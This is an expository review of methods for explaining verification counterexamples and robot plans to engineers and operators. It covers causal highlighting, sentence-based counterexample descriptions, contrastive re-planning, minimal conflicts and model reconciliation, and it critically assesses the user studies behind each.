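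Suppose a rule requires a gate to be closed, a lamp to be lit and a horn to be on at every moment. At the start, the gate is open, and the lamp and horn are off. Closing the gate alone would not remove the failure, so the open gate is not critical. It is still a cause, because closing the gate would have removed the failure if the lamp and horn had been on. The unlit lamp and the silent horn are causes for the same reason.

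Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the lengths of the formula and the trace, but which sometimes marks entries that are not causes by the definition. An earlier draft, *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), includes a three-variable example of this error.

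IBM built the method into its verification platform, RuleBase PE, which marks the causes with red dots on every counterexample. The search extended one trace from the draft in jumps of 20 steps, so the trace ran well past the failure, but the reader can use the dots to go straight to step 12. Beer and colleagues claim that the dots make a counterexample substantially quicker to understand, but they base this on experience and report no study. Chockler, a member of the team, later wrote that users relied on the feature extensively.

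If a trace has too many dots, a program could rank them by degree of responsibility, a measure Chockler describes. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a cause critical. The open gate has a responsibility of 1/3, because the lamp and the horn would both have to change first. If the gate had been the only fault, its responsibility would have been 1. Calculating every value is feasible only for very small systems, but searching for causes whose responsibility exceeds a threshold is manageable for real ones.

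Similar reasoning can expose an empty "satisfied" verdict. If part of a rule could take its least favourable value without changing the verdict, the rule may hold for an uninteresting reason. Chockler cites an IBM team that found that about 20 per cent of specifications passed in this way during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

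IBM designed the red dots for a verification engineer who wrote the rule and wants to know where the trace breaks it. They would be little help to a warehouse operator. The formula □ ¬human has only one variable, so if the robot goes through cells 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9, the only dot falls on "human" at the last step. The dot shows the operator only that the robot entered the human zone. To explain how it got there, a program needs the model, which Beer and colleagues left out so that their method would work with any verifier.

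HyperVis, a tool by Horak and colleagues, shows the system model along with a text explanation. It highlights the causes of the violation in the formula, a diagram of the system and a table of the runs. Six domain experts responded well to the tool in feedback sessions, but the sessions recorded their impressions and did not test what they understood.

### How six sentences become four

Feng and colleagues search for a critical subsystem and its description at the same time. They build every sentence from one template, "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩", where the proposition is a label such as "in charging station". Five actions and twelve labels give 60 possible sentences with a single label. The simplest description of the warehouse counterexample has one sentence for each of its six cells.

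| Cell | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot moves south when in charging station. |
| 4 | The robot moves south when south of charging station. |
| 5 | The robot moves south when north of pick-up area. |
| 7 | The robot moves east when west of pick-up area. |
| 8 | The robot moves north when in pick-up area. |
| 9 | The robot stops when in human zone. |

An explanation is *sound* if, for each sentence, at least one state of the counterexample has the sentence's label and the sentence's action is available there. It is *complete* if, for every state of the counterexample, exactly one sentence pairs a label of that state with the action the robot takes there. It is *minimal* if it has as few sentences as possible.

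To find a minimal explanation, Feng and colleagues set up a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. There are three kinds of unknown:

- p(s), between 0 and 1, is the probability of reaching the human zone from state s within the subsystem.
- θ(s, α) is 1 if the robot takes action α in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- μ(α, ι) is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence with action α and label ι, and 0 otherwise.

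The solver minimizes the sum of all the μ(α, ι), which is the number of sentences. It must also satisfy five constraints:

1. p(s̄) > λ. From the starting state s̄, the probability of reaching the human zone exceeds the limit λ, here 0.3. Without this constraint, the best explanation would have no sentences.
2. p(s) = 1 for the human zone itself.
3. p(s) ≤ (1 − θ(s, α)) + Σ P(s, α, s′) · p(s′), for every other state and every action available there. If the robot takes the action, the bracket is 0, and p(s) can be no higher than the average risk of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. If it does not, the bracket is 1 and the constraint has no effect.
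4. p(s) ≤ Σ θ(s, α). If the solver chooses no action for a state, its probability is 0 and it drops out of the counterexample.
5. θ(s, α) ≤ Σ μ(α, ι), where the sum covers the labels of state s. If the robot takes an action in a state, at least one sentence must describe it.

For cell 1 and the action "move south", the third constraint becomes p(1) ≤ (1 − θ(1, south)) + 0.1 p(2) + 0.9 p(4).

The fifth constraint reduces the number of sentences. The robot moves south in cells 1, 4 and 5, and all three have the label "north of pick-up area". "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" therefore covers all three, so the sentences for cells 1 and 4 are unnecessary and four sentences remain. A second program orders them by following the robot from its starting cell and adding each sentence when it is first needed.

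An implementation based on the paper needs three corrections. The fifth constraint, as printed, leaves out the human zone, so nothing forces the solver to include the sentence about stopping there, although the reported result has it. The third constraint allows circular support. If the robot stays in a cell for good, the constraint becomes p(s) ≤ p(s), which is true even when p(s) = 1, so the program needs an extra check that the human zone is reachable. The ordering program also keeps no record of the cells it has visited, so it would never finish if the robot's route contains a loop, as the warehouse route does.

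### Following the four sentences on the map

An operator might test the explanation by tracing the robot's path with a finger. The robot starts in cell 1, moves south to cells 4 and 7, then east to the pick-up area in cell 8. From there it moves north to cell 5. Because cell 5 is north of the pick-up area, the robot moves south to cell 8 again. It repeats these two moves forever, so a robot that followed the four sentences exactly would never enter the human zone.

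The robot enters the human zone when it tries to go north from cell 8 but slips east into cell 9. The sentences don't mention that moves can fail, and they don't include any probability or the limit of 0.3. They still count as complete because the definition of completeness covers only the action in each cell.

The loop also matters, because the risk grows as the robot repeats it. The paper's text gives the chance of a slip only for cell 1, where it is 0.1. If the chance is the same in every cell, a robot that leaves the pick-up area three times has at most a 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 chance of entering the human zone, which is within the limit. It would have to leave at least four times to break the rule. If we also count any slip out of the six cells as harmless, the total risk for a robot that keeps going back and forth is about 0.43.

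The violation therefore comes from a robot that collects parts and keeps turning back. This can happen because the model records only which cell the robot is in, so the robot behaves the same way in cell 5 whether or not it is carrying anything. A robot that left the pick-up area once and went on to deliver could stay well under the limit. An operator who read the four sentences as an ordinary delivery run might conclude that the pick-up area is too close to the human zone and ask for a new layout, when a better rule for cell 5 might be enough.

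The merged sentence can also mislead on its own. Cell 1 counts as north of the pick-up area because it is in a more northerly row, and by that standard so do cells 2, 3 and 6. The counterexample contains none of those three cells, so it does not support the claim that the robot moves south from them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and call the explanation an over-approximation. The problem could matter within seconds, because the robot's first move south takes it to cell 2 one time in ten.

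An operator with a map could also find a contradiction. Cell 1 is north and west of the pick-up area, so the robot should go south from there according to one sentence and east according to another. This conflict does not arise in the model because cell 1 lacks the label "west of pick-up area", but an operator would not know that.

If slips are equally likely everywhere, a person could explain the violation like this: "The robot can go back and forth between the pick-up area and the cell to its north. Each time it leaves the pick-up area, it has a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the human zone. After enough trips, the total risk is above the limit." This explanation is one sentence shorter than the minimal one, but the template can't produce any of its sentences.

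Feng and colleagues also ran the method on larger warehouses, with a limit of 0.1 and a magnetic field that disturbed the robot's sensors. For comparison, they ran the older search for the subsystem with the fewest states.

| Cells in the map | Cells in the counterexample | Sentences | Seconds | Fewest cells possible (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 3 | 1.39 | 9 (0.11) |
| 400 | 39 | 3 | 4.43 | 19 (24.86) |
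| 900 | 29 | 3 | 1.54 | none found in an hour |
| 1,600 | 79 | 3 | 17.45 | none found in an hour |
| 2,500 | 99 | 3 | 32.33 | none found in an hour |

The method is fast enough to use. The number of sentences does not grow with the map, partly because the layout stayed the same as the number of cells increased, so the same few labels covered larger areas. The solver accepts larger counterexamples in exchange for shorter descriptions, and on the 400-cell map its counterexample has twice as many cells as necessary. On the largest map, each sentence covers 33 cells on average, and the more cells share a label, the more easily a sentence can be false of some of them. Feng and colleagues report no test on people, so nobody knows how often readers would draw wrong conclusions from these sentences.

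### What Bosch engineers did with an explanation

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, tested an explained counterexample on people. They began by surveying 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all of whom had some knowledge of formal methods. Formal notation was at least slightly hard for 44 per cent and at least slightly easy for 34 per cent. Identifying the inconsistent specifications was hard for 73 per cent. Of the 39 who rated the next step, 77 per cent found it hard to understand what the inconsistency was, as did 7 of the 11 self-described experts.

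Thirteen engineers with a background in formal methods then took part in an experiment in which they tried to find a fault in a system of components. Each component has a contract that specifies its assumptions and guarantees. A verifier checks whether the components' guarantees together ensure the system's guarantee, and produces a counterexample if they don't.

In the first test, the engineers worked on an airbag system using the verifier's raw output. They then watched a video about the explanation method and, within fifteen days, took a second test on a power steering system, this time with an explanation. The explanation listed the conflicting guarantees, written in near-English, and their components. It also highlighted the faulty step of the trace and gave the value a variable should have had there.

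| Task | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Identified at least some of them | 5 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Of those, gave the correct reason | 4 of 5 | 11 of 13 |
| Of those, gave a correct fix | 4 of 5 | 9 of 13 |
| Gave the correct behaviour, of those who tried | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

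More engineers located the fault with the explanation than from raw output, but the explanation contained the answers to the questions about components and specifications, so participants mainly had to recognise them. Even so, four of them picked out only some of the specifications. Giving the reason and proposing a fix are better tests of understanding. Engineers who had located the fault did about equally well at these with and without the explanation, though the five who located it from raw output were probably among the most skilled. Two participants commented that the explanation helped them find the problem but that fixing it was still hard.

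Kaleeswaran and colleagues describe the improvement in identifying components and specifications as significant but report no significance test. A simple one counts only the people whose result changed. Five more engineers identified all the specifications in the second test than in the first. Even if nobody did worse, the chance of all five changes going the same way is 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. For identifying at least some of the specifications, eight people improved and none got worse, which gives 2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.008, so that difference is unlikely to be luck.

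The improvement may still not be due to the explanation. No control group saw raw output both times, so the engineers may have improved because they had practised on the airbag system. The two systems also differed, so the size of any benefit cannot be estimated. However, two features of the design put the explanation at a disadvantage. Most participants found the power steering system difficult and the airbag system easy, and the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which the verifier does not do. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021), in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, had accepted these limits in advance because they thought it too ambitious to find the 30 to 40 engineers with the right background that they wanted for a true experiment.

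The engineers' opinions were more favourable than their answers. Six of the 13 thought they had understood the raw output, and 12 thought they had understood the explanation. All 13 agreed that the explanation saved time and made them more confident, compared with six for the raw output on each point. The time saving is self-reported, because the researchers could not reliably time people working remotely. The participants answered anonymously, but they knew that the researchers had developed the method, which may have made them generous. When asked whether they would use the method in their own projects, four were positive, five were negative and four had no opinion. The main objection was that it did not fit their existing tools.

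The study therefore gives some reason to think that a selective explanation helps engineers locate a fault, but it doesn't show that the same explanation would help an operator. Every participant had encountered formal methods at university, and even the three self-described novices could probably make sense of a listing of states and variables. They were also doing an engineer's task, repairing a specification. A warehouse supervisor with the same counterexample has to decide whether to let the robot run, and participants didn't have to make that kind of decision in the experiment.

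## Answering "why not the other plan?" and "why is there no plan?"

A supervisor deciding whether to let a robot run often has another plan in mind. "Why does it go north?" may mean "why north rather than west?", and an accurate description of the northern route would not answer that. Answering it takes a contrastive explanation, which must address the alternative as well as the plan.

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planning problems and collected 168 questions, of which 151 compared the plan with an alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action at all. The participants already knew how the problems worked, so a new operator might ask more about what the robot can do.

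### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by planning again. Their example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves in a ring. Pallet 1 must go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare each shelf before a pallet can go on it, and cannot do so while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time.

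In the original plan, Tom prepares both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.0 minutes. After three minutes, Tom is at shelf 6, beside pallet 2. An operator might ask why Tom doesn't pick up that pallet.

1. The operator chooses a type of question from a menu and fills in the details: why does Tom not load pallet 2 at shelf 6?
2. The program adds a new fact to the planning model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6". Only the loading action can make it true.
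3. The program adds this fact to the goal, so every valid plan must now include the action.
4. The planner solves the new problem and returns a plan that takes 23.5 minutes.
5. A separate program checks that the new plan also obeys the original model.
6. The screen shows both plans side by side with their durations, and colours mark the actions that the planner has added, removed or moved.

The operator learns that Tom can load the pallet, but that the job then takes 3.5 minutes longer. In the new plan, Tom has to prepare shelf 1 and drive back for the pallet, and Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes because Tom needs shelf 6. The program does not point out these reasons for the delay, so the operator has to find them by comparing two lists of 13 actions.

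The comparison depends on how good the planner's plans are. Here the original plan is the fastest possible, so no alternative can beat it, but there may be a faster plan in which Tom loads the pallet than the one the planner found. On larger problems, the original plan may not be the best either. When Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions, one suggested replacement shortened a plan by about a third. An operator who asks "why not?" should therefore sometimes be told that the alternative is better. The two plans may also be equally good. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that covers this case by explaining that the planner arrived at its route by chance.

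Operators also need to compare risk and broken rules. Take the nine-cell warehouse again, and suppose that a robot going north from the pick-up area slips into the human zone one time in ten, and that no other slip can take it there. The options from the pick-up area then look like this:

| Direction | Fewest moves to the delivery area | Probability of entering the human zone | Limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
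| North, as planned | 3 | 0.1 | kept |
| West | 5 | 0 | kept |
| East | usually never arrives | at least 0.9 | broken |

A planner that treats the limit as fixed would return no plan for the eastern route, so the operator would have nothing to compare. To show how the route breaks the limit, the program has to lift the limit while generating the hypothetical plan and then run the verifier on that plan.

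Krarup and colleagues tried their tool on 20 volunteers, who questioned the plan for Tom and Jerry until they felt they understood it. Ten saw the two plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Its median satisfaction rating was 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 in the other group.

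Both groups received a new plan in answer to each question, so the study shows that people liked the highlighting but doesn't show that re-planning helped them. It also did not test what participants could predict or judge afterwards. The reported significance is overstated. A t value of 5.57 from 20 people would give p ≈ 0.00003, but the paper reports p ≈ 0.0000001, which is consistent with a test on about 160 answers. The analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of several statements as if they came from different people.

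### Vague questions and slow answers

A menu of question types makes the operator name the alternative they have in mind, which prevents a "why" question from being misunderstood. The bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, supposedly replied that banks are where the money is. Krarup and colleagues point out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question could also have meant why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

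The menu is limited to terms from the planning model. An operator who thinks that pallet 1 took too long to arrive cannot ask about it directly, because the model has no way to restrict the time between two actions. The operator has to ask several questions about when each action happens instead.

Even a precise question may leave out the operator's reason for asking it. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a plan in which Tom makes a detour, prepares shelf 4 and never uses it. This plan satisfies the constraint, but an operator who had a use for shelf 4 in mind learns nothing about that use. Similarly, Tom can satisfy the constraint that he must load pallet 2 by lifting the pallet and putting it straight back. Krarup and colleagues hope to develop constraints that also require the suggested action to contribute to the goal.

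Answers usually come fast enough. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems, and for each problem the median time added to the original planning time was under four seconds. But the planner failed to answer 86 of the questions within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest. The failure rate was highest, at 30 out of 120, for questions about why the plan included an action at all, which is the type that people asked most often.

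Some of those actions were probably indispensable. One plan had only 12 actions, and the planner failed in all ten attempts to find an alternative that left one of them out. But it did not prove that any of the 86 problems was impossible, so the screen should display "no plan found in three minutes" rather than "there is no other plan".

The planner also handled most longer conversations. In a test of 12 successive questions about each of 30 problems, with every answer adding a constraint, it answered all 12 for 20 problems. The others failed after 2 to 10 questions, usually because of one difficult constraint rather than a gradual slowdown in planning. Four of the ten experts who filled in a questionnaire for Brandao and colleagues suggested that users would also ask why the program takes so long to find a path, which re-planning cannot answer.

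### Letting the program choose the alternative

Re-planning on request works only if the operator has an alternative to suggest. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, let the program choose one. Their robot drives through a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, which depends on how private the areas on its route are. The planner combines these into a single cost:

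C = k₁ × time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ express how much each measure matters. An operator who sees only the chosen route cannot tell whether the robot's weights match their own.

The alternatives are Pareto-optimal plans, meaning no other plan improves one measure without making another worse. This excludes pointless comparisons, such as with a route that is both slower and more dangerous. For each measure, the program sets a target somewhat better than the current plan achieves, then looks for the plan with the best weighted total among those that meet it. The measure itself gets very little weight in this search, so the other measures decide between the plans that qualify. If no plan does better on the measure, the program reports that the current value is already the best possible.

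The target must be far enough from the current value, because a tiny improvement may produce a near copy of the original plan. The program can also accept a plan that falls slightly short of the target, as long as it still improves on the original. With three measures, the operator sees at most three alternatives.

A sentence template then presents the alternative, its gain and loss, and the reason for rejecting it. For the nine-cell warehouse, it would give: "I could reduce the chance of entering the human zone from 10 per cent to zero by leaving the pick-up area to the west instead. However, this would take two more moves. I decided not to do that because the lower risk is not worth the longer route." A supervisor may well disagree with this trade-off, which the northern route alone would not have revealed. A rule with a fixed limit should stay out of the weighted sum, because a large enough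 saving of time could otherwise outweigh a violation.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether each of three proposed routes was the best available at those prices. Half of the scenarios had a better route than the one proposed. Everyone saw the proposed route on a map with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with the trade-off sentences, while the 49 in the control group did not.

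The explanations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. For a typical participant and question, their statistical model implies these chances of a right answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
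| The proposed route is the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better route exists | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people approved more than half of the routes they should have rejected, much as readers of specifications leaned towards "valid" in the first experiment by Siu and colleagues. With explanations, people approved about a quarter of these routes. Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (effect size 0.43). A combined score from −4 to 4, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 points (effect size 0.62), so the effect was not just a general rise in confidence.

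Part of the improvement came from arithmetic. Participants who had a price list and the figures for each alternative could add up the costs and compare them, while the control group had to find a better route on the map. This benefit is real, but it may come mostly from seeing the alternatives rather than from reading the sentences. Operators would also find the comparison harder than the participants did, because they have no exact price for a second of delay or a collision.

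### Requirements that cannot hold together

When no plan can meet a request, the explanation can include a minimal conflict, which is a set of requirements that cannot all be met together, although the rest could be met if any one were dropped.

Suppose that every move in the nine-cell warehouse succeeds. The robot starts at the charging station in cell 1, and the supervisor makes three demands:

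- **Deadline:** deliver the parts within eight moves.
- **Crate:** first fetch an empty crate from the delivery area.
- **West exit:** leave the pick-up area only to the west.

An ordinary delivery takes six moves. Fetching the crate and leaving to the west each add two, but the deadline allows only one of these detours.

| Demand given up | Shortest plan that meets the other two |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 moves |
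| Crate | 8 moves: 1, 4, 7, 8, 7, 4, 5, 2, 3 |
| West exit | 8 moves: 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 8, 5, 2, 3 |

The three demands are therefore a minimal conflict, so the supervisor can resolve it by dropping any one of them. If the explanation mentioned only the deadline, the supervisor would not learn about the other two options.

A program can find a minimal conflict by removing demands one at a time, restoring a demand only if its removal makes a plan possible. The demands left at the end form a minimal conflict, but there may be others. Suppose the supervisor also wants the robot to pass through the charging station between pick-up and delivery. This adds two moves to an ordinary delivery but none to one that leaves by the west exit, because that route can already pass through cell 1. The deadline, the crate and the charging stop now form a second minimal conflict, the same size as the first.

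The conflict the program finds depends on what it removes first. If it starts by removing the charging stop, it finds the conflict that involves the west exit. A supervisor who sees only this answer might give up the west exit, try again and still get no plan. Giving up the crate, or extending the deadline to ten moves, would have resolved both conflicts. Showing every minimal conflict, or at least suggesting a change that resolves them all, would be more useful, but it takes more computing. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014), a paper on robot specifications that no controller can satisfy, notes that such a diagnosis requires finding many conflicts.

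The method in *Unsynthesizable Cores* treats the assumptions about the environment as fixed and searches for a minimal conflict among the robot's guarantees. Its answers would therefore never include helpful changes a person could make to the environment, such as keeping a door open.

A list of conflicting formulas is little use to someone who gave the instructions in everyday language. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes one of the first systems to also explain the failure in everyday language. The system turns a user's instructions into a controller guaranteed to carry them out, if one exists. Otherwise, it identifies a succinct cause of failure so that the user can revise the request. The paper uses a robot assistant in a hospital as an example.

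To trace a conflict back to the user's own sentences, a program has to record which sentence produced each formula. It can then find a minimal conflict among the formulas and look up the sentences they came from. The supervisor in the example would see the sentences about the deadline, the crate and the west exit, and could change one of them. If the program mistranslated a sentence, though, the supervisor would see their own words marked as conflicting even though what they meant was possible.

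### Which goals exclude which

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested explanations based on minimal conflicts with people who had more wishes than a plan could satisfy. Their tool computes all the minimal conflicts in advance, and the user chooses which wishes to enforce. If those wishes conflict, the tool lists the conflicts. Otherwise it produces a plan, and the user can ask why the plan does not satisfy another wish. The tool then shows either what the user would have to give up to satisfy that wish or that it is possible alongside the enforced ones. In one task, a parent could not take a friend to the sports centre, a child to the music school and a grandmother to the supermarket in the same afternoon, though any two of these trips would fit.

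The researchers gave each wish a number of points and paid participants a bonus for plans with high totals. Each of three tasks had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions. Participants had up to 30 minutes.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Advantage in points for people who could ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| Package delivery | 15 | 37 | significant from 15 minutes |
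| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | not significant |

Points are a better test than a satisfaction rating because participants had to use what they had learned to choose a plan. The benefit disappeared in the task with the most conflicts, where the lists of answers could also be longest. Other differences between the tasks could explain this, and Eifler and colleagues suggest experience with the tool. Among people who had already done another task, the gap on the rover task was wider but still not significant.

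The groups were also not quite comparable. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, but had no equivalent way to exclude less engaged people from the other group. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect participants' effort. The three results are also not independent, because half of the participants did all three tasks.

Knowing that three wishes conflict does not explain why. When the researchers asked the group that had received no explanations what they would have liked, 16 per cent of the answers were requests for information about conflicts between wishes. Another 14 per cent were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

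### Finding the rule that makes the difference

A program can look for the reason one plan is better than another by removing a detail from the problem and checking whether the difference disappears. Researchers call the simplified problem an abstraction. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company whose planner chooses truck 1 over truck 2. If removing the weight limit on a bridge makes the two trucks equally fast, then the weight limit explains the choice.

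Two measures show how good such an explanation is. Convergence is the share of the difference that disappears:

convergence = 1 − (difference after removal) / (difference before removal)

Perturbation is how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan, as a share of that cost. The best explanation has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0. Removing all driving times would also make the two trucks equal, but the original plan would then cost much less, and the operator would learn nothing about the trucks.

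The same calculation works for Tom and Jerry. Suppose we drop the rule that only one robot fits at a shelf and keep each robot's route the same. Jerry no longer has to wait, and the job ends at 20.5 minutes, when Tom puts down pallet 2. The original plan still takes 20.0 minutes, so the difference falls from 3.5 minutes to 0.5, a convergence of about 0.86. The program could now show the operator that most of the delay comes from the two robots needing the same shelf.

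The method also covers requests that have no plan, if the program gives the missing plan a very high cost and looks for something to remove that makes the problem solvable. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, a paper on unsolvable planning problems, likewise uses abstractions to produce compact explanations that people can understand, unlike a formal certificate of unsolvability.

To find out whether people explain plans this way themselves, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems with their best plans. Participants explained in writing why an added constraint made each plan worse or impossible. The researchers matched 151 of the 160 explanations to at least one abstraction. They classed 123 of the 160 as causal, because these gave a reason for the difference, and the other 37 as descriptive, because these only described it.

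The 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the coders counted an explanation as an abstraction if it mentioned a relevant condition or duration, and it is hard to explain a plan without mentioning one. The significance tests also treated eight explanations from the same person as independent. The more informative finding is that only 71 of the 151 explanations contained a single abstraction, though the researchers had expected all of them to. A program that always stops at one cause would therefore include less than people often do.

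People also made mistakes. Of the 265 abstractions the researchers extracted from the explanations, 48 did not reduce the difference at all. One question about a satellite accounted for 27 of these errors. Many participants blamed the extra time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing other things. They misunderstood how the satellite worked even though they had both plans and a description of the task in front of them.

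## Correcting only what the operator has wrong

A method called model reconciliation looks for mistaken beliefs like the one about the satellite. The program holds the robot's model of the task and an estimate of the operator's model. It searches for the fewest corrections to the operator's model that would make the robot's plan the best one under that model too. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) because explanations had usually relied on the planner's model alone, which the paper calls a soliloquy.

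### Three routes through a damaged building

Suppose a robot has to get from the entrance of a damaged building to a laboratory. Its operator is outside with the original floor plan. The north corridor would take 4 minutes and the south corridor 7. A hole in the store room wall would open a third route, which would take 5 minutes. The robot takes the south corridor because the building has changed in ways the operator doesn't know about.

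| Part of the building | Operator believes | Robot has found |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | clear | blocked |
| Store-room wall | intact | collapsed |
| Far door of the store room | clear | blocked |
| Basement stairs | clear | blocked |

The south corridor looks like a three-minute detour to the operator. One correction, that the north corridor is blocked, is enough to explain the detour. The operator still thinks the store-room wall is intact, so the south corridor now seems to be the only way through.

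Then a firefighter tells the operator, correctly, that the store-room wall has collapsed. The robot now seems to be ignoring a 5-minute route. The explanation is still accurate, but it no longer justifies the plan. If it had also mentioned the blocked far door, it would still justify the plan after the firefighter's news.

Chakraborti and colleagues define this difference formally. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan fails there, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan is π\*. M_H is the estimate of the operator's model, and M̂ is that estimate after the explanation. Γ(M) is the set of facts in model M, and Γ(M) Δ Γ(M_H) is the set of facts on which M and M_H differ.

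- **Complete:** C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂). After the explanation, no other plan looks cheaper to the operator.
- **Concise:** |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(M_H)|, the number of corrections, is as small as possible.
- **Monotonic:** C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′) for M̂ and for every model M′ that adds further corrections from the robot's model. The explanation stays complete whatever else the operator learns from that model.

"Complete" has a different meaning here from the one Feng and colleagues gave it, which required a sentence for every state in the counterexample.

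| Explanation | Corrections in the example | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences that concern the robot's own route | none | no | no |
| Shortest complete explanation | north corridor | yes | no |
| Shortest monotonic explanation | north corridor, far door | yes | yes |
| Every difference | all four | yes | yes |

An explanation limited to the robot's own route would be empty here, because the operator already has the south corridor right.

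Facts that an operator learns later can also make a good plan look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. An operator who knows none of this will wonder why the plan includes tucking. The shortest explanation is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in. If the operator later learns that the torso must be down too, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. An explanation that mentioned from the start that tucking lowers the torso would prevent this.

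To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the operator's model and adds corrections one at a time. After each addition, it runs a planner to check whether any plan is still better than the robot's. It first tries corrections to actions in either the robot's plan or the one the operator would expect. The search can be slow. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete problems such as finding the exact causes of a failure in a trace.

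There may also be more than one shortest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value some corrections more than others that would justify the plan equally well. The difference could be serious for an operator who is also directing rescuers. None of the shorter explanations in the table mentions the basement stairs, because the stairs don't affect the robot's route, so the operator could send someone down them. To include such facts, the program would have to give them extra weight. The search allows this, but a person would have to decide which facts deserve it.

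### What people explained and what they accepted

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2019), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method with simulated search-and-rescue maps. In the first of two studies, 22 students saw a robot's route on an accurate map, with a teammate's outdated map beside it. They marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. Each student did this for 12 plans.

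The 12 students who received no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones. So people can produce such explanations but don't necessarily choose to. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so marking everything had little downside.

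This study can't show whether people naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs, because the researchers had shown participants how to mark corrections and asked them to do it. Participants were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They saw an outdated map and the robot's plan, and judged whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or skip the question. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also threatened a penalty of 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.

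Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right choice. But after a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the plan was the best possible, so someone who took any explanation as reassurance would have done just as well. Better evidence comes from five maps on which some people received an incomplete explanation, which showed only that the plan would work. Participants mostly judged these cases correctly too. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

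The study also tested whether the method can predict when people want an explanation. In theory, they should ask when the plan looks worse than another on their own map, but participants didn't ask in about 40 per cent of these cases. They did ask about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their map. The scoring explains part of the second figure, since asking lowered a participant's score less than accepting an impossible plan did. The other likely reason is that the method assumes the operator can work out the best plan from what they believe. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, suggest assuming only that the operator's plans come within a set margin of the best.

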